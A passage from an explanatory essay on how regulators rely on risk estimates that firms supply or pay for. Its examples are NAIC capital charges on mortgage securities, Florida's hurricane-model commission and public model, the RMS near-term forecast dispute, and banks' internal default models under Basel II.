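The bigger the gap, the worse the designation. For a life insurer under the charges then in force, the same security could receive very different treatment:

| Carrying value | Gap | Designation | Capital required |
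|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | 6 (worst) | $30 million |
| $85 million | 17.6% | 5 | $19.6 million |
| $75 million | 6.7% | 3 | $3.5 million |
| $70 million | 0% | 1 (best) | $0.28 million |

Few securities would have stayed in the top row, because accounting rules made a life insurer write a security down to its market price once the gap exceeded 26.5%. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) point out in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the market price was usually below the intrinsic price, so the write-down typically moved the security from the worst designation to the best.

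The NAIC considered the carrying value to avoid punishing insurers twice. An insurer that has written its security down from $100 million to $70 million has already lost $30 million of its own funds. But the write-down covers only the expected loss, and capital is meant to absorb losses beyond that. In the example, the insurer has a one-in-four chance of losing at least another $15 million and holds $0.28 million in capital against it. If the security had a CCC rating, the old rules would have required $16.1 million.

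Becker and Opp compare two bonds to show what the formula misses. The same comparison can be made here between the risky security and one certain to pay exactly $70 million. Both have the same expected loss and get the same designation, although the owner of the second can lose nothing more. The old rules would have treated that safe security too harshly, so the insurers had a fair complaint. The new rules fixed this, but they also treated the risky security as if it were safe.

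PIMCO estimated each security's losses under five scenarios, but the NAIC's formula used only the average, so it could not distinguish between two securities with the same average loss but different losses in the harsher scenarios. The NAIC could have based a capital buffer on those harsher scenarios without any extra modelling.

### What insurers did with the relief

Becker, Opp and Saidi combined records of US insurers' holdings and trades from 2005 to 2015 with credit ratings and the confidential loss estimates. They estimate that by 2010 insurers' capital requirements were more than $18 billion lower than they would have been under ratings. By 2015 the capital requirement for mortgage securities was about 92% lower than under the old rules.

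Insurers used to sell many securities after a downgrade, partly because the downgrade raised their capital requirement. After the reform, they became less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities, but their response to other downgraded bonds changed little. Life insurers were 2.2 percentage points less likely than before to sell a mortgage security that fell from the lowest investment grade to the category below. The average chance of a sale in any year was about 13%.

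Something else about mortgage securities might have changed after the crisis, so the researchers also compared securities just above and just below the formula's cutoffs. A security with a gap of 2.9% had a capital charge of 1.3%, and one with a gap of 3% had a charge of 4.6%, though the two were almost equally risky. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell securities just above a cutoff than those just below it. Property and casualty insurers responded at only one of the five cutoffs. This is good evidence that capital charges influenced life insurers' sales, though it comes from the minority of securities with a large enough gap to be near a cutoff.

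High-yield securities, those rated below investment grade, grew from 22% of insurers' mortgage holdings in 2009 to 34% in 2015, but stayed at about 5% of their other rated bonds. By 2015, mortgage securities made up only about 8% of insurers' bond portfolios but 40% of their high-yield assets. Most of the increase came from insurers keeping old securities. They also bought a larger share of new high-yield mortgage securities, but there were too few of these to add much risk.

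### A biased consultant or a lenient rule

Capital requirements could have been lower because a consultant underestimated losses or because the formula was lenient regardless of the consultant's estimates. Critics at the time focused on the consultant. A press report quoted by The CRE Review (2010) said that consumer groups worried about optimistic economic assumptions, while the treatment of carrying values had been "largely off the radar screen."

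Concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, because PIMCO and BlackRock invested in the kinds of securities they were assessing. A low loss estimate could support the price of securities in their own funds. It would also reduce the capital that insurers, their potential clients, had to hold. But a manager hoping to buy cheaply might prefer a high estimate that pushed insurers to sell. PIMCO's parent company, Allianz, was an insurer, though its US businesses held almost none of these securities.

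The NAIC required bidders to have procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and these were again among its criteria when it chose BlackRock from 16 bidders in 2010 (ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Selects Blackrock Solutions to Model Commercial Mortgage-Backed Securities*). Individual estimates were harder to check because, although the NAIC controlled the scenarios, the consultant owned the model that turned them into losses.

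Becker and Opp looked for signs that either firm had assessed securities too favourably when it was about to sell them. They found instead that both firms gave lower loss estimates to securities they later bought. Each firm's purchases and loss estimates could simply have reflected the same view of the securities. The later study with Saidi found no unusual pattern. These tests are good at detecting a plan to inflate prices and sell, but they can't rule out favourable treatment of securities that a firm intended to keep.

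Both firms estimated lower losses on securities that insurers held in larger amounts, even after Becker and Opp accounted for ratings, market prices and the firms' own holdings. Insurers may have picked better securities in ways the data don't capture, but the researchers thought this unlikely. The firms may instead have favoured insurers, either to please potential clients or because they believed the NAIC wanted to give insurers relief.

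The loss estimates predicted defaults and losses about as well as ratings did, and each contained information the other lacked. But the formula lost much of that information when it combined the estimates with carrying values. More than 10% of the residential securities with the best designation later defaulted, compared with under 1% of those that would have received it based on ratings. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new system, because the researchers defined default using ratings, and a security that an insurer has already written down can default without causing a further loss. But the new capital requirements also ranked residential securities by risk no better than the old ones did, and ranked commercial securities clearly worse.

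A stricter consultant would have helped only a little. If PIMCO had put the expected loss in the example at $35 million, the insurer carrying the security at $70 million would have needed $3.2 million in capital instead of $0.28 million. That is still less than the extra $5 million it should then expect to lose, so no capital would be left to cover losses in a harsher scenario. The formula, which the regulators wrote, was therefore a more serious fault than the consultant's estimate.

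### Relief in a crisis

The best defence of the reform is that insurers badly needed relief. *A Post-Mortem of the Life Insurance Industry's Bid for Capital* (Barnes, Bohn and Martin) found that life insurers across the industry were short of capital during the crisis. Raising new funds was difficult, and a sixfold increase in the requirement could have forced many insurers to sell the same securities at once. Those sales would have pushed prices down further and caused losses for other holders. The published version of the sales study, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), fits this account, as it found that financially constrained insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded securities.

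The NAIC could have avoided forced sales without making the change permanent or applying it to securities issued after the crisis. It could have phased in the higher requirements or limited the relief to securities that insurers already owned. Insurers also bought these securities for reasons unrelated to avoiding forced sales. Retirement Income Journal describes research by Kirti and Sarin, who found that life insurers bought large amounts of them after being taken over by private equity firms.

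Regulators did not present the reform as emergency relief either. Kermitt Brooks, the New York official whose task force reviewed the trade group's proposal, said it was a way to measure risk accurately, not "a capital-relief initiative." If regulators had called it relief, they would have found it harder to avoid setting an end date.

Large life insurers gained the most, and by 2012 MetLife and the pension insurer TIAA had together saved $3 billion in capital requirements. Becker and Opp consider the results consistent with industry influence. But large life insurers would be expected to gain the most from any relief for mortgage securities, because they held so many of them. The industry proposed the change and regulators adopted it within about three months, which is stronger evidence of influence.

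### What the NAIC models itself

In 2016 BlackRock replaced PIMCO and became the only outside modeller for both kinds of mortgage security, under a three-year contract reported in Insurance Asset Risk's *BlackRock given NAIC modelling role*. The NAIC's own Structured Securities Group oversees the process, which starts with an economic forecast, followed by estimates of how many borrowers will default, which investors will bear the losses and what each security is worth. Since 2014 the group has also analysed securities that transfer mortgage risk from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to investors, but the NAIC still relies on the vendor's proprietary model for ordinary mortgage securities.

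The group went further with collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), proposing its own modelling method in December 2022, according to BlackRock's bulletin for insurers, *NAIC Fall 2022 National Meeting Key Updates*. The next year it formed a working group with industry to test the method on three or four sample deals, according to BlackRock's *Key Updates from the 2023 NAIC Spring National Meeting*. The 2023 bulletin also invited readers to discuss regulatory changes with BlackRock's insurance team, which shows how an asset manager can work for the NAIC while seeking business from the insurers the NAIC regulates.

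The NAIC added CLOs to its list of modelled securities effective at the end of 2025, but regulators had already moved to stop the model from determining designations before actuaries finished reviewing the capital charges. The August 2026 proposal to return to ratings could leave the in-house model with no role in setting capital requirements.

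## Private hurricane models and Florida's public alternative

State insurance regulators also review the prices that insurers charge homeowners. On a hurricane coast, much of the price depends on a computer model owned by a private company that the insurer chooses and pays. The modelling company is therefore a firm-paid assessor, and the insurer submits the company's estimate to the regulator in a rate filing, which is a request to set or change prices.

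Insurers turned to these catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Their older methods relied on a few years of losses and did not account for coastal population growth or the weakness of many buildings, according to *Steps Could Be Taken to Reduce the Public Hurricane Loss Projection Model's…* (2011) by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office.

### From a simulated storm to a price

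A hurricane model generates thousands of years of simulated storms, based on the record of real ones. It then calculates the wind speed each storm would bring to each insured house. A damage function converts the wind speed into the share of the house's value that would be lost, depending on features such as its age, walls and roof. The model subtracts the deductible, which the homeowner pays, to find the insurer's loss. The average loss per simulated year is the hurricane part of the premium, before expenses and profit.

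The invented figures below are for a house insured for $300,000 with a $6,000 deductible.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Damage | Insurer pays | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | $9,000 (3% of value) | $3,000 | $150 |
| Strong | 1% | $60,000 (20%) | $54,000 | $540 |
| Extreme | 0.2% | $210,000 (70%) | $204,000 | $408 |
| Total | | | | $1,098 |

If the modeller assumes that every kind of storm is 40% more frequent, the total rises by 40%, to $1,537. A change to the damage function can be harder to notice. Raising the weak storm's damage from 3% to 4% of the house's value doubles what the insurer pays for that storm, because the deductible stays the same, and adds 14% to the total. A regulator who sees only the total cannot tell which assumption changed or whether the modeller had good evidence for the change.

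In the 1990s, Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation could reject an unfair price, but modelling companies generally gave insurers loss estimates without a full account of the assumptions behind them. OPPAGA reports that this made it hard for the office to judge whether a price was fair. Hiring more examiners would not have solved the problem, because the companies treated their methods as trade secrets.

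### Florida's commission

In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models insurers may use. Its 12 unpaid members are state officials, university experts and actuaries, including one actuary employed by an insurer. Under section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, an insurer must estimate its hurricane losses with a model the commission accepts and may not adjust that model.

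The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revises its standards every odd-numbered year. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out six groups of standards: meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial calculations, software, and general matters such as staff qualifications. A modeller files a long public document explaining how its model meets each standard. For the current round, the commission will check these documents for gaps in January 2027, send experts to the modellers by April and vote between May and July.

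The experts, called the Professional Team, include meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists. The State Board of Administration, which houses the commission, selects and contracts them, so they are consultants hired by the regulator. At the modeller's office they inspect data and code and supervise runs of the model, so that the company cannot recalibrate it just to produce the results the team wants to see.

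In May 2025, examiners reviewed an update that had raised one modeller's estimate of average losses across Florida by only 0.8%. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025) breaks this down into a 4.2% increase from revised storm records and a 3.5% reduction from treating more houses as retrofitted. An examiner who saw only the net change would have had little reason to ask about either change.

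Modellers would not reveal trade secrets in public meetings, where competitors could hear them. Since 2005 the law has let the commission discuss these secrets in closed sessions. The modeller removes any page of the experts' notes that contains a secret, and staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope until the closed session. The experts may discuss the secrets with commissioners only in that session. Commissioners then vote in public, though some of the evidence they considered stays secret.

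Florida's state hurricane fund pays for the experts, staff and travel needed to review hurricane models. The fund charges insurers premiums and reimburses part of their hurricane losses, so insurers bear the cost of the reviews much as they would under a levy. According to OPPAGA, the experts' work and travel for one model cost $83,513 in 2010–11. At that rate, reviewing six models would cost about $500,000 every two years.

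As of August 2026, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepted hurricane models from six organisations (*Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards*, 2026). Five are companies, and the sixth is Florida International University (FIU), which runs the state's public model.

When the commission accepts a model as "accurate", it means only that the model meets the commission's standards. The commission tells the experts to verify information, not to give opinions on whether a model is appropriate. Models can also differ widely. Insurance Journal reported in 2006 that private models' estimates of losses from Hurricane Wilma had ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, when the actual figure was $6.9 billion. Insurers may not adjust a model, but they can still choose the accepted model that best supports the price they want.

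In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The state's chief financial officer fills all five. The commission needs seven members present to vote, so a single absence could have prevented a vote. Members are unpaid, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the vacancies.

### A second model

The commission reviews a model's methods but does not give the insurance regulator a separate estimate for a particular filing. In 2000 the legislature authorised a public model to provide one, and the next year the regulator hired Florida International University to build it. The model came into use in March 2006, and the commission accepted it in August 2007 through the same process it uses for private models.

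The first version of the public model cost $2.7 million to develop, compared with a reported $6 million to $10 million for a private model. In 2010–11 the regulator paid FIU $588,409, mostly to run and maintain the model, and requested 62 analyses of insurers' data, an average of about $9,500 per analysis. The full cost was higher, because FIU spent $724,000 on the model that year, and OPPAGA's figures for donated staff time, discounted computing and help from a federal weather agency add about $340,000 a year.

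When an insurer asks for a new price, FIU runs the same policies through the public model, and the regulator compares the result with the insurer's. If the insurer's model produced $1,537 for the house in the example and the public model produced $1,098, the regulator could ask why the insurer's figure was 40% higher. FIU also checks the insurer's policy data, which can reveal errors unrelated to the private model. This process gives every filing a rough check, unlike random inspections, which are thorough but cover only a few filings.

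Regulators can use a second model to find where estimates disagree, but not to tell which estimate is right. The two models start from much the same storm records and have to meet the same standards, so they can agree because they share a mistake. The public model did well on Hurricane Wilma, with an estimate of $7 billion, but one storm is a weak test. Its main advantage is that FIU publishes the model's assumptions and methods, so outsiders can check them for mistakes.

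The state also gave FIU access to insurers' loss records, which section 627.06281 of the Florida Statutes requires insurers to supply within 30 days of a written request. Without that access, even a university with more money would have struggled to calibrate a damage function.

Even at this price, the legislature asked OPPAGA whether the model could pay for itself. OPPAGA set out three options: end state funding, gradually replace it with fees from insurers that chose to use the model, or continue it. The fees were an unreliable source of money because the number of private insurers using the model had fallen from 21 to 12 in a year. A levy on every insurer that files hurricane rates would have been steadier, but OPPAGA did not include it. Officials at the regulator said they would need no extra staff if the model closed, because they would rely more on past results and on the private models'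 figures.

### The near-term dispute

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion. In May 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a leading modeller that is now part of Moody's, changed its standard estimate of how often hurricanes strike from the long-run average to a forecast for the next five years, because it expected more storms than usual to come ashore, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Updates Hurricane Model* (2006).

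RMS based the forecast on statistical analysis and a panel of experts. Clark (2009) reports that the new view raised expected insured losses by about 40% nationwide and by close to 50% in Florida, the Gulf states and the Southeast. The other two large modellers, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, introduced near-term versions with similar increases. RMS promoted its version the most, recommending it to insurers, rating agencies and regulators for all standard uses. AIR warned against relying too heavily on near-term estimates even as it released its own (AIR Worldwide, *White Paper Cautions Against Over-reliance on Near-term View of Hurricane Risk*, 2006).

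Two consumer groups asked the NAIC to reject the new models: the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice, which later criticised the NAIC's use of PIMCO. Insurance Journal's *'Near Term' Hurricane Models Used by Insurers Under Fire* reports their complaint that near-term models had raised estimated losses by up to 90% in some places. The groups also said RMS had admitted consulting its insurer clients about the change, and J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation called the company "a vehicle for collusive pricing."

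RMS denied collusion. Its spokesman argued that a model based only on the long-run average had clear limitations, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Defends 'Near Term' Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007). Clients did not necessarily dictate the result just because RMS consulted them, and two record years gave modellers an honest reason to revise their estimates. But RMS sold its model to companies that could use a higher estimate to justify higher prices. Pielke (2010), in *82 billion prediction*, thought this appearance of a conflict of interest strengthened the case for RMS to give up near-term forecasts.

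The models' effect on prices is uncertain. Hunter blamed them for sharp increases along the coast, but insurers had just suffered enormous losses and would probably have raised prices anyway. A 40% increase in expected hurricane losses raises the premium by less than 40%, because the premium also covers fires, thefts and expenses.

Florida's review process stopped the new model from supporting rate filings there. After RMS submitted it to the commission, the expert team found that it failed several standards. RMS could have asked for a second visit or argued its case before the commissioners, but withdrew the model in May 2007, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. EQECAT had avoided the problem by submitting only its long-term model and offering the near-term version to clients separately.

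Georgia also blocked the near-term model. The consumer groups said the other 16 coastal states had not, and residents there were paying more as a result. Georgia's decision suggests that a regulator can refuse a contested method without a public model of its own. RMS had announced the change, which helped, because a regulator with no experts could easily miss a small, unannounced adjustment to a damage function.

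Near-term forecasts could still affect Florida homeowners' premiums, because the state's ban covered insurers' rate filings but not the reinsurers that insure them. A reinsurer that used a near-term model could charge the insurer more, and the insurer could try to pass the cost on to homeowners. Under section 627.062 of the Florida Statutes, the regulator considers the cost of reinsurance, among other factors, when it reviews a rate.

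### How the forecast turned out

The five years from 2006 to 2010 were unusually quiet.

| | Hurricanes reaching the US, 2006–10 | Insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 8.5 | $50 billion |
| RMS's forecast | at least 11 | $67.2 billion |
| What happened | 4 | $15.2 billion |

The actual and forecast losses come from a study by Karen Clark's consultancy, which Artemis summarised in *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*. Both loss figures are based on an assumed long-run average of $10 billion a year. The forecast number of hurricanes comes from St. John's *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model*. Clark was running AIR, RMS's rival, when the near-term models came out, so she was not a neutral judge, but the storm count does not depend on her work.

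RMS argued that a short lull proves little. Its chief scientist, Robert Muir-Wood, had already made that argument about the first two years in a reply published in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (Pielke, 2007). A rough calculation partly supports him. If hurricanes arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of four or fewer striking in five years is about 7% at the long-run rate and about 1.5% at a rate of 11 in five years. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2006 should have favoured the long-run rate by about four to one at the end of 2010.

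The forecast did badly, but five years of storms were not enough to establish whether it was wrong. Even that inconclusive test was possible only after homeowners had paid five years of premiums. A regulator therefore cannot wait until a modeller's record shows a bias and has to judge the method in advance.

Careful review may also encourage regulators to trust models too much. In *The Prediction Racket*, Weinkle (2013) argues that Florida's officials used catastrophe models to reduce uncertainty about future losses but ended up identifying more and more risk.

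### Cheaper substitutes in other states

In 2011 Florida was the only state with a public hurricane model. Louisiana instead required insurers and modellers to fill in forms about their models and results. These forms cost little and let examiners compare answers from year to year, but firms still supply the assessments, and the regulator has no estimate of its own.

In 2014, after a two-year process involving independent experts, South Carolina approved seven private models from AIR, EQECAT and RMS and required insurers to use at least one of them, Insurance Journal reported. The state excluded versions based on short-term forecasts or unusually warm seas, which ruled out changes like the one RMS had made in 2006.

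The state's lawmakers also ordered a study of a public model. Ray Farmer, the insurance commissioner, said the cost of maintaining one was a factor. Jack Nicholson, who ran Florida's hurricane fund, warned that a public model needs constant work because private modellers keep changing theirs. A small state would pay about the same fixed costs as Florida but have fewer filings to check, so a limited budget is a plausible reason for relying on private models here.

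States can share some of that cost. *A Proposal to Establish a Catastrophe (CAT) Modeling "Center of Excellence"* (2021), written by NAIC staff, argued that regulators needed the same knowledge and tools as the insurers they supervise. It called access to modellers' proprietary information a "stumbling block." The centre would sign confidentiality agreements with modellers, keep their documents on a platform open only to regulators, train state staff and run models for research.

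The proposal mentioned recruiting only two people, a research analyst and someone to manage relations with modellers and state departments, both paid from the NAIC's existing budget. The centre would not approve models or review rate filings, so each state would still have to decide whether a particular estimate was reasonable. The NAIC had also done some of its early work on wildfire with RMS, so regulators were partly learning about models from a company that sells them.

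California has had the same argument about wildfire models, which it recently began letting insurers use to set prices. When the state published draft rules in March 2024, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that they did not specify whether or how the insurance department would test a model for bias and accuracy. *As Drafted, Insurance Commissioner's Proposed Rules for Insurance Catastrophe Models Preserve Secrecy* (2024), the group's statement, said the review seemed to focus mainly on what companies could keep secret. The draft would have let outside groups examine a model if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but Consumer Watchdog argued that this was pointless if the groups could not tell the public what they found.

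Florida's reviewers also keep modellers' secrets, but they work to detailed published standards, and the regulator can compare private models' results with those of a model whose methods are public. A confidential review can therefore still be useful. Consumer Watchdog wanted California to build a public model too. Florida took about five years to bring its own into use, and a state starting from scratch would have to rely on private models in the meantime.

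## Banks' own risk models in capital rules

Florida's insurers buy their hurricane estimates from a modelling company, whereas large banks use internal models to estimate how likely their borrowers are to default. Many of these banks use the estimates to calculate their own capital requirements, so the bank supplies the assessment itself and nobody chooses or pays an outside assessor.

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards have no legal force until its members write them into law. The committee's first standard, Basel I, made banks hold as much capital against a loan to a very safe company as against a loan to a weak one. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Haselmann and Vig, 2015) compares this to a flat tax, which penalised banks for holding safe assets.

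Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use a standard approach, in which the rules set the capital charge for each type of loan, or ask their supervisor for permission to use their own models.

### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

A bank with permission estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD). In the advanced version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose (LGD) and the amount the borrower would owe at the time (EAD). In the basic version the rules supply the other figures, including a loss of 45% on an ordinary unsecured loan to a company. The capital requirement is then

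capital = EAD × LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment.

The bad-year default rate is the share of similar loans that would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. It equals N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)], where N is the normal distribution, G is its inverse and R is an assumed correlation between borrowers. The bank subtracts PD from this rate because its ordinary income and reserves should cover the losses it expects. The maturity adjustment raises the charge for longer loans.

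For a $100 million loan with two and a half years to run and a PD of 1%, the bad-year default rate is 14.03% and the maturity adjustment is 1.26. The capital requirement is $100 million × 0.45 × (0.1403 − 0.01) × 1.26 = $7.39 million. Basel II scaled the results up by 6%, which the table leaves out.

| PD the bank reports | Bad-year default rate | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.4% | $3.96 million |
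| 0.5% | 9.8% | $5.57 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | $7.39 million |
| 1.5% | 16.9% | $8.45 million |
| 2% | 19.0% | $9.19 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default from 1% to 0.5% frees $1.8 million of capital on a $100 million loan, although the loan and the borrower have not changed. Under the standard approach, a loan of that size to a company with no credit rating required $8 million of capital, whatever the bank thought of the borrower.

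### What the supervisor approves

German supervisors certified models one portfolio at a time and delayed each approval until they felt comfortable that the model was reliable. They approved the method, and the bank then applied it to thousands of borrowers and reported the results.

The supervisor cannot easily see which models the bank built but decided not to submit. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) calls this a "hidden model" problem and distinguishes it from honest error, which can produce the same numbers.

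A supervisor needs a long time to detect a bad credit model by comparing its estimates with actual defaults, because each estimate covers a whole year and few borrowers default. A bank's model of its trading losses makes a forecast every day, so a supervisor can compare about 250 forecasts a year with the actual losses. Since 1996, the Basel rules have raised a bank's capital requirement when its trading losses exceed the forecast too often.

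Suppose a bank reports a 0.5% annual probability of default on each of 200 loans, and so forecasts one default a year, when the true probability is 1%. If the loans default independently, there is still a 40% chance of one default or none in the first year, so a supervisor would often find nothing wrong with a model that understates the risk by half. In practice defaults cluster, so two or three years with few defaults are even less informative.

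Colliard adds that some models differ only in their predictions for disasters. By the time a disaster shows that the optimistic model was wrong, the bank that used it may have failed, and the regulator cannot penalise a failed bank.

### What happened in Germany

German banks moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so researchers could compare loans already under a bank's own model with loans still awaiting approval. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig made this comparison using loan-level data from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. They found that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

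Based on the table above, a bank that reports a 0.5% default rate on loans that actually default at 1% to 1.5% holds a quarter to a third less capital than it should.

Banks reported lower default probabilities for loans already under their own models than for loans not yet moved to them, yet the modelled loans defaulted more often and the losses on them were higher. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also compared loans to the same company in the same year. Banks again reported less risk on the loans whose capital requirements depended on their models.

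The financial crisis began just as the new rules came in, and it could have made even honest forecasts inaccurate. But loans in both groups went through the same crisis, and Haselmann and Vig report that the gap appeared in every year up to 2012.

Banks also charged higher interest on loans their models graded as safer. The researchers take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of their reports. The evidence is indirect, because interest rates also depend on other loan terms. But it resembles the pattern in privately rated bonds, where insurers received extra interest for risk that the ratings did not reflect.

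Colliard's theory suggests a way to distinguish strategic underreporting from honest error. If the mistakes were honest, their size should not depend on how much a bank stood to gain. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) report, in the Journal of Finance version of the German study, that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

Large US banks often lend jointly to one company through a syndicated loan, and each bank makes its own estimate of the risk. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) summarises a study by Plosser and Santos that compared these estimates and found systematic differences between banks. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities, and their estimates explained loan prices less well. Poor modelling alone probably doesn't account for the lower estimates, because it should produce estimates that are too high about as often as too low.

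A supervisor could run the same comparison cheaply because it already receives the estimates. The comparison would show which banks to question first, but it would not reveal the true risk or any bias that all the banks shared.

The German reform also favoured large banks. Complying with the model-based approach was expensive, so only the larger banks adopted it. Their capital requirements fell, and they increased lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach.

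### When a regulator should look less closely

Leitner, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and Yilmaz, of the Wharton School, show that supervisors can make matters worse by finding every model a bank has built, even if looking costs them nothing. A bank that expects the regulator to use its best model against it may decide not to build that model.

In their example, scaled up here, a bank owes $100 million and holds $100 million in cash and some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that will either pay $200 million or fail completely. Four situations are equally likely, and nobody knows which is real unless the bank builds a model to find out.

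| Situation | Chance of success | Other assets | Total gain from the project | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $30 million | −$80 million | −$17 million |
| B | 40% | $30 million | −$20 million | $22 million |
| C | 40% | $80 million | −$20 million | −$8 million |
| D | 80% | $100 million | $60 million | $60 million |

The conflict arises in situation B, where the project loses $20 million on average. The project has a 60% chance of failing, and if it fails, the bank's creditors recover only $30 million of the $100 million they are owed. Their expected loss is therefore 0.6 × $70 million = $42 million. Shareholders gain that $42 million minus the $20 million the project loses, or $22 million on average, so they want the bank to invest in both B and D. The regulator wants it to invest only in D.

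The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a crude one that shows only whether it is A. If the regulator sees every model, it allows the project only in D when the bank builds the detailed one. When the bank builds only the crude one, the regulator allows the project in B, C and D, because the average gain across those three is positive. Shareholders do better with the crude model, so the bank builds only that.

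| What the regulator sees | What the bank builds | When it invests | Average total gain | Shareholders' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | Crude model only | B, C, D | $5 million | $18.5 million |
| Crude model only | Both models | B, D | $10 million | $20.5 million |

When the regulator agrees to see only the crude model, the bank can safely build the detailed one for its own use. It then avoids the project in C, where its shareholders would lose too. The total gain doubles, although the bank still makes the bad investment in B.

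If the bank has only $80 million of debt, the regulator should instead look at everything, because the bank will still build the detailed model. Shareholders can push less of the loss onto creditors, and even with the regulator watching, they gain $15 million from the detailed model, compared with $12.5 million from the crude one.

Leitner and Yilmaz find that a regulator should look closely when a bank gains either a great deal or very little from good information. In the first case, the bank will produce the information regardless. In the second, it would do so only if the regulator looked so rarely that it learned almost nothing. Between these extremes, it makes sense to look less. Leitner and Yilmaz also find that banks produce more information when good public models already exist, which is a further argument for something like Florida's public hurricane model.

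A supervisor would struggle to apply this advice because it would have to know how much each bank gains from information and keep a promise not to look. The regulator in the example also makes only one decision, whether to allow a project. When a bank's reported number sets its capital requirement, as in Germany, hiding a better model also lets the bank hold less capital. The example is therefore a reason to show some restraint in searching a bank's private work, but not a reason to accept the submitted model without testing it.

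### The SEC's investment-bank programme

In 2004 the SEC, the US securities regulator, offered large investment banks a similar arrangement. A firm could calculate the capital of its brokerage business with mathematical models and scenario tests if its parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. Five groups without another main supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They wanted the lower capital requirements that came with using the models, and European law would otherwise have restricted their business in Europe because no US regulator supervised them as groups.

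Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), about 13 people monitored the firms in the programme, in teams of three per firm, mainly through meetings and the firms' own filings. A separate inspection office had seven people and no head. It took over inspections of the groups in March 2007 and had not completed one 18 months later. Unfinished inspections did not make a firm more likely to be caught using a model that understated its risk, however high the penalty.

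The SEC approved four of the five firms before finishing the inspections meant to verify their applications. Its rule required outside auditors, paid by the firms, to report on each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff, without explicit authority, let the firms' internal auditors do the work instead.

Mortgages were the main danger at Bear Stearns, but the inspector general's expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, concluded that the necessary review of its mortgage models apparently never took place. The firm's risk managers specialised in exotic derivatives, and its model reviewers sat at the same desk as the traders. Bear Stearns used its main risk measure, an estimate of the most it was likely to lose over a given period, more for reporting to regulators than for managing risk.

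Bear Stearns met the programme's capital requirement throughout, including in its final week. Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' funds, so a 3% fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out those funds. The programme set no limit on this ratio. The SEC's older rule had limited some brokers' debt to 15 times their capital, but that limit applied to the brokerage subsidiary and used a different measure of capital, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

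The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed Bear Stearns's collapse on a sudden loss of confidence that cut off even secured loans. The SEC's inspector general thought that too little capital could have made lenders unwilling to fund the firm, but did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse. The SEC ended its voluntary supervision programme in September 2008, and Cox said that "voluntary regulation does not work," American Banker reported in *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

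### How much the budget explains

The SEC was short of staff. After the collapse, Cox asked Congress for dedicated funding to expand the programme from about 25 people to 40. More inspectors could have finished the inspections and might have forced a review of the mortgage models.

But the existing staff had already noticed much of what went wrong. They knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings were growing and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits. In 2006 they identified the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis less than a year later. They did not make the firm reduce those risks, and Kyle thought they behaved as if they had no power to demand more capital while the official ratio stayed above 10%. Firms could also leave the programme, which would have made it awkward to impose tougher terms even with fifteen more staff.

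Well-funded supervisors adopted internal models too. The Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fund themselves from their own income rather than from a legislature's annual budget. They could also have applied a standard capital charge, which is cheaper to supervise because there are no models to certify. Basel II is therefore unlikely to have been meant to save staff.

Its designers wanted capital to follow risk more closely and hoped to encourage better risk management. According to Leitner and Yilmaz, the underlying idea was that banks may know more than regulators about their own risks, because they need good models for their own investments. The German interest rates suggest that they did. The designers' mistake was to expect banks to report what they knew when a lower risk estimate would save them money.

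A small budget does little to explain why supervisors accepted banks' own risk models, though it helps explain why the SEC checked those models so poorly.

### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee completed Basel III, a further set of standards that limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, the modelled requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of what a revised standard approach would require.

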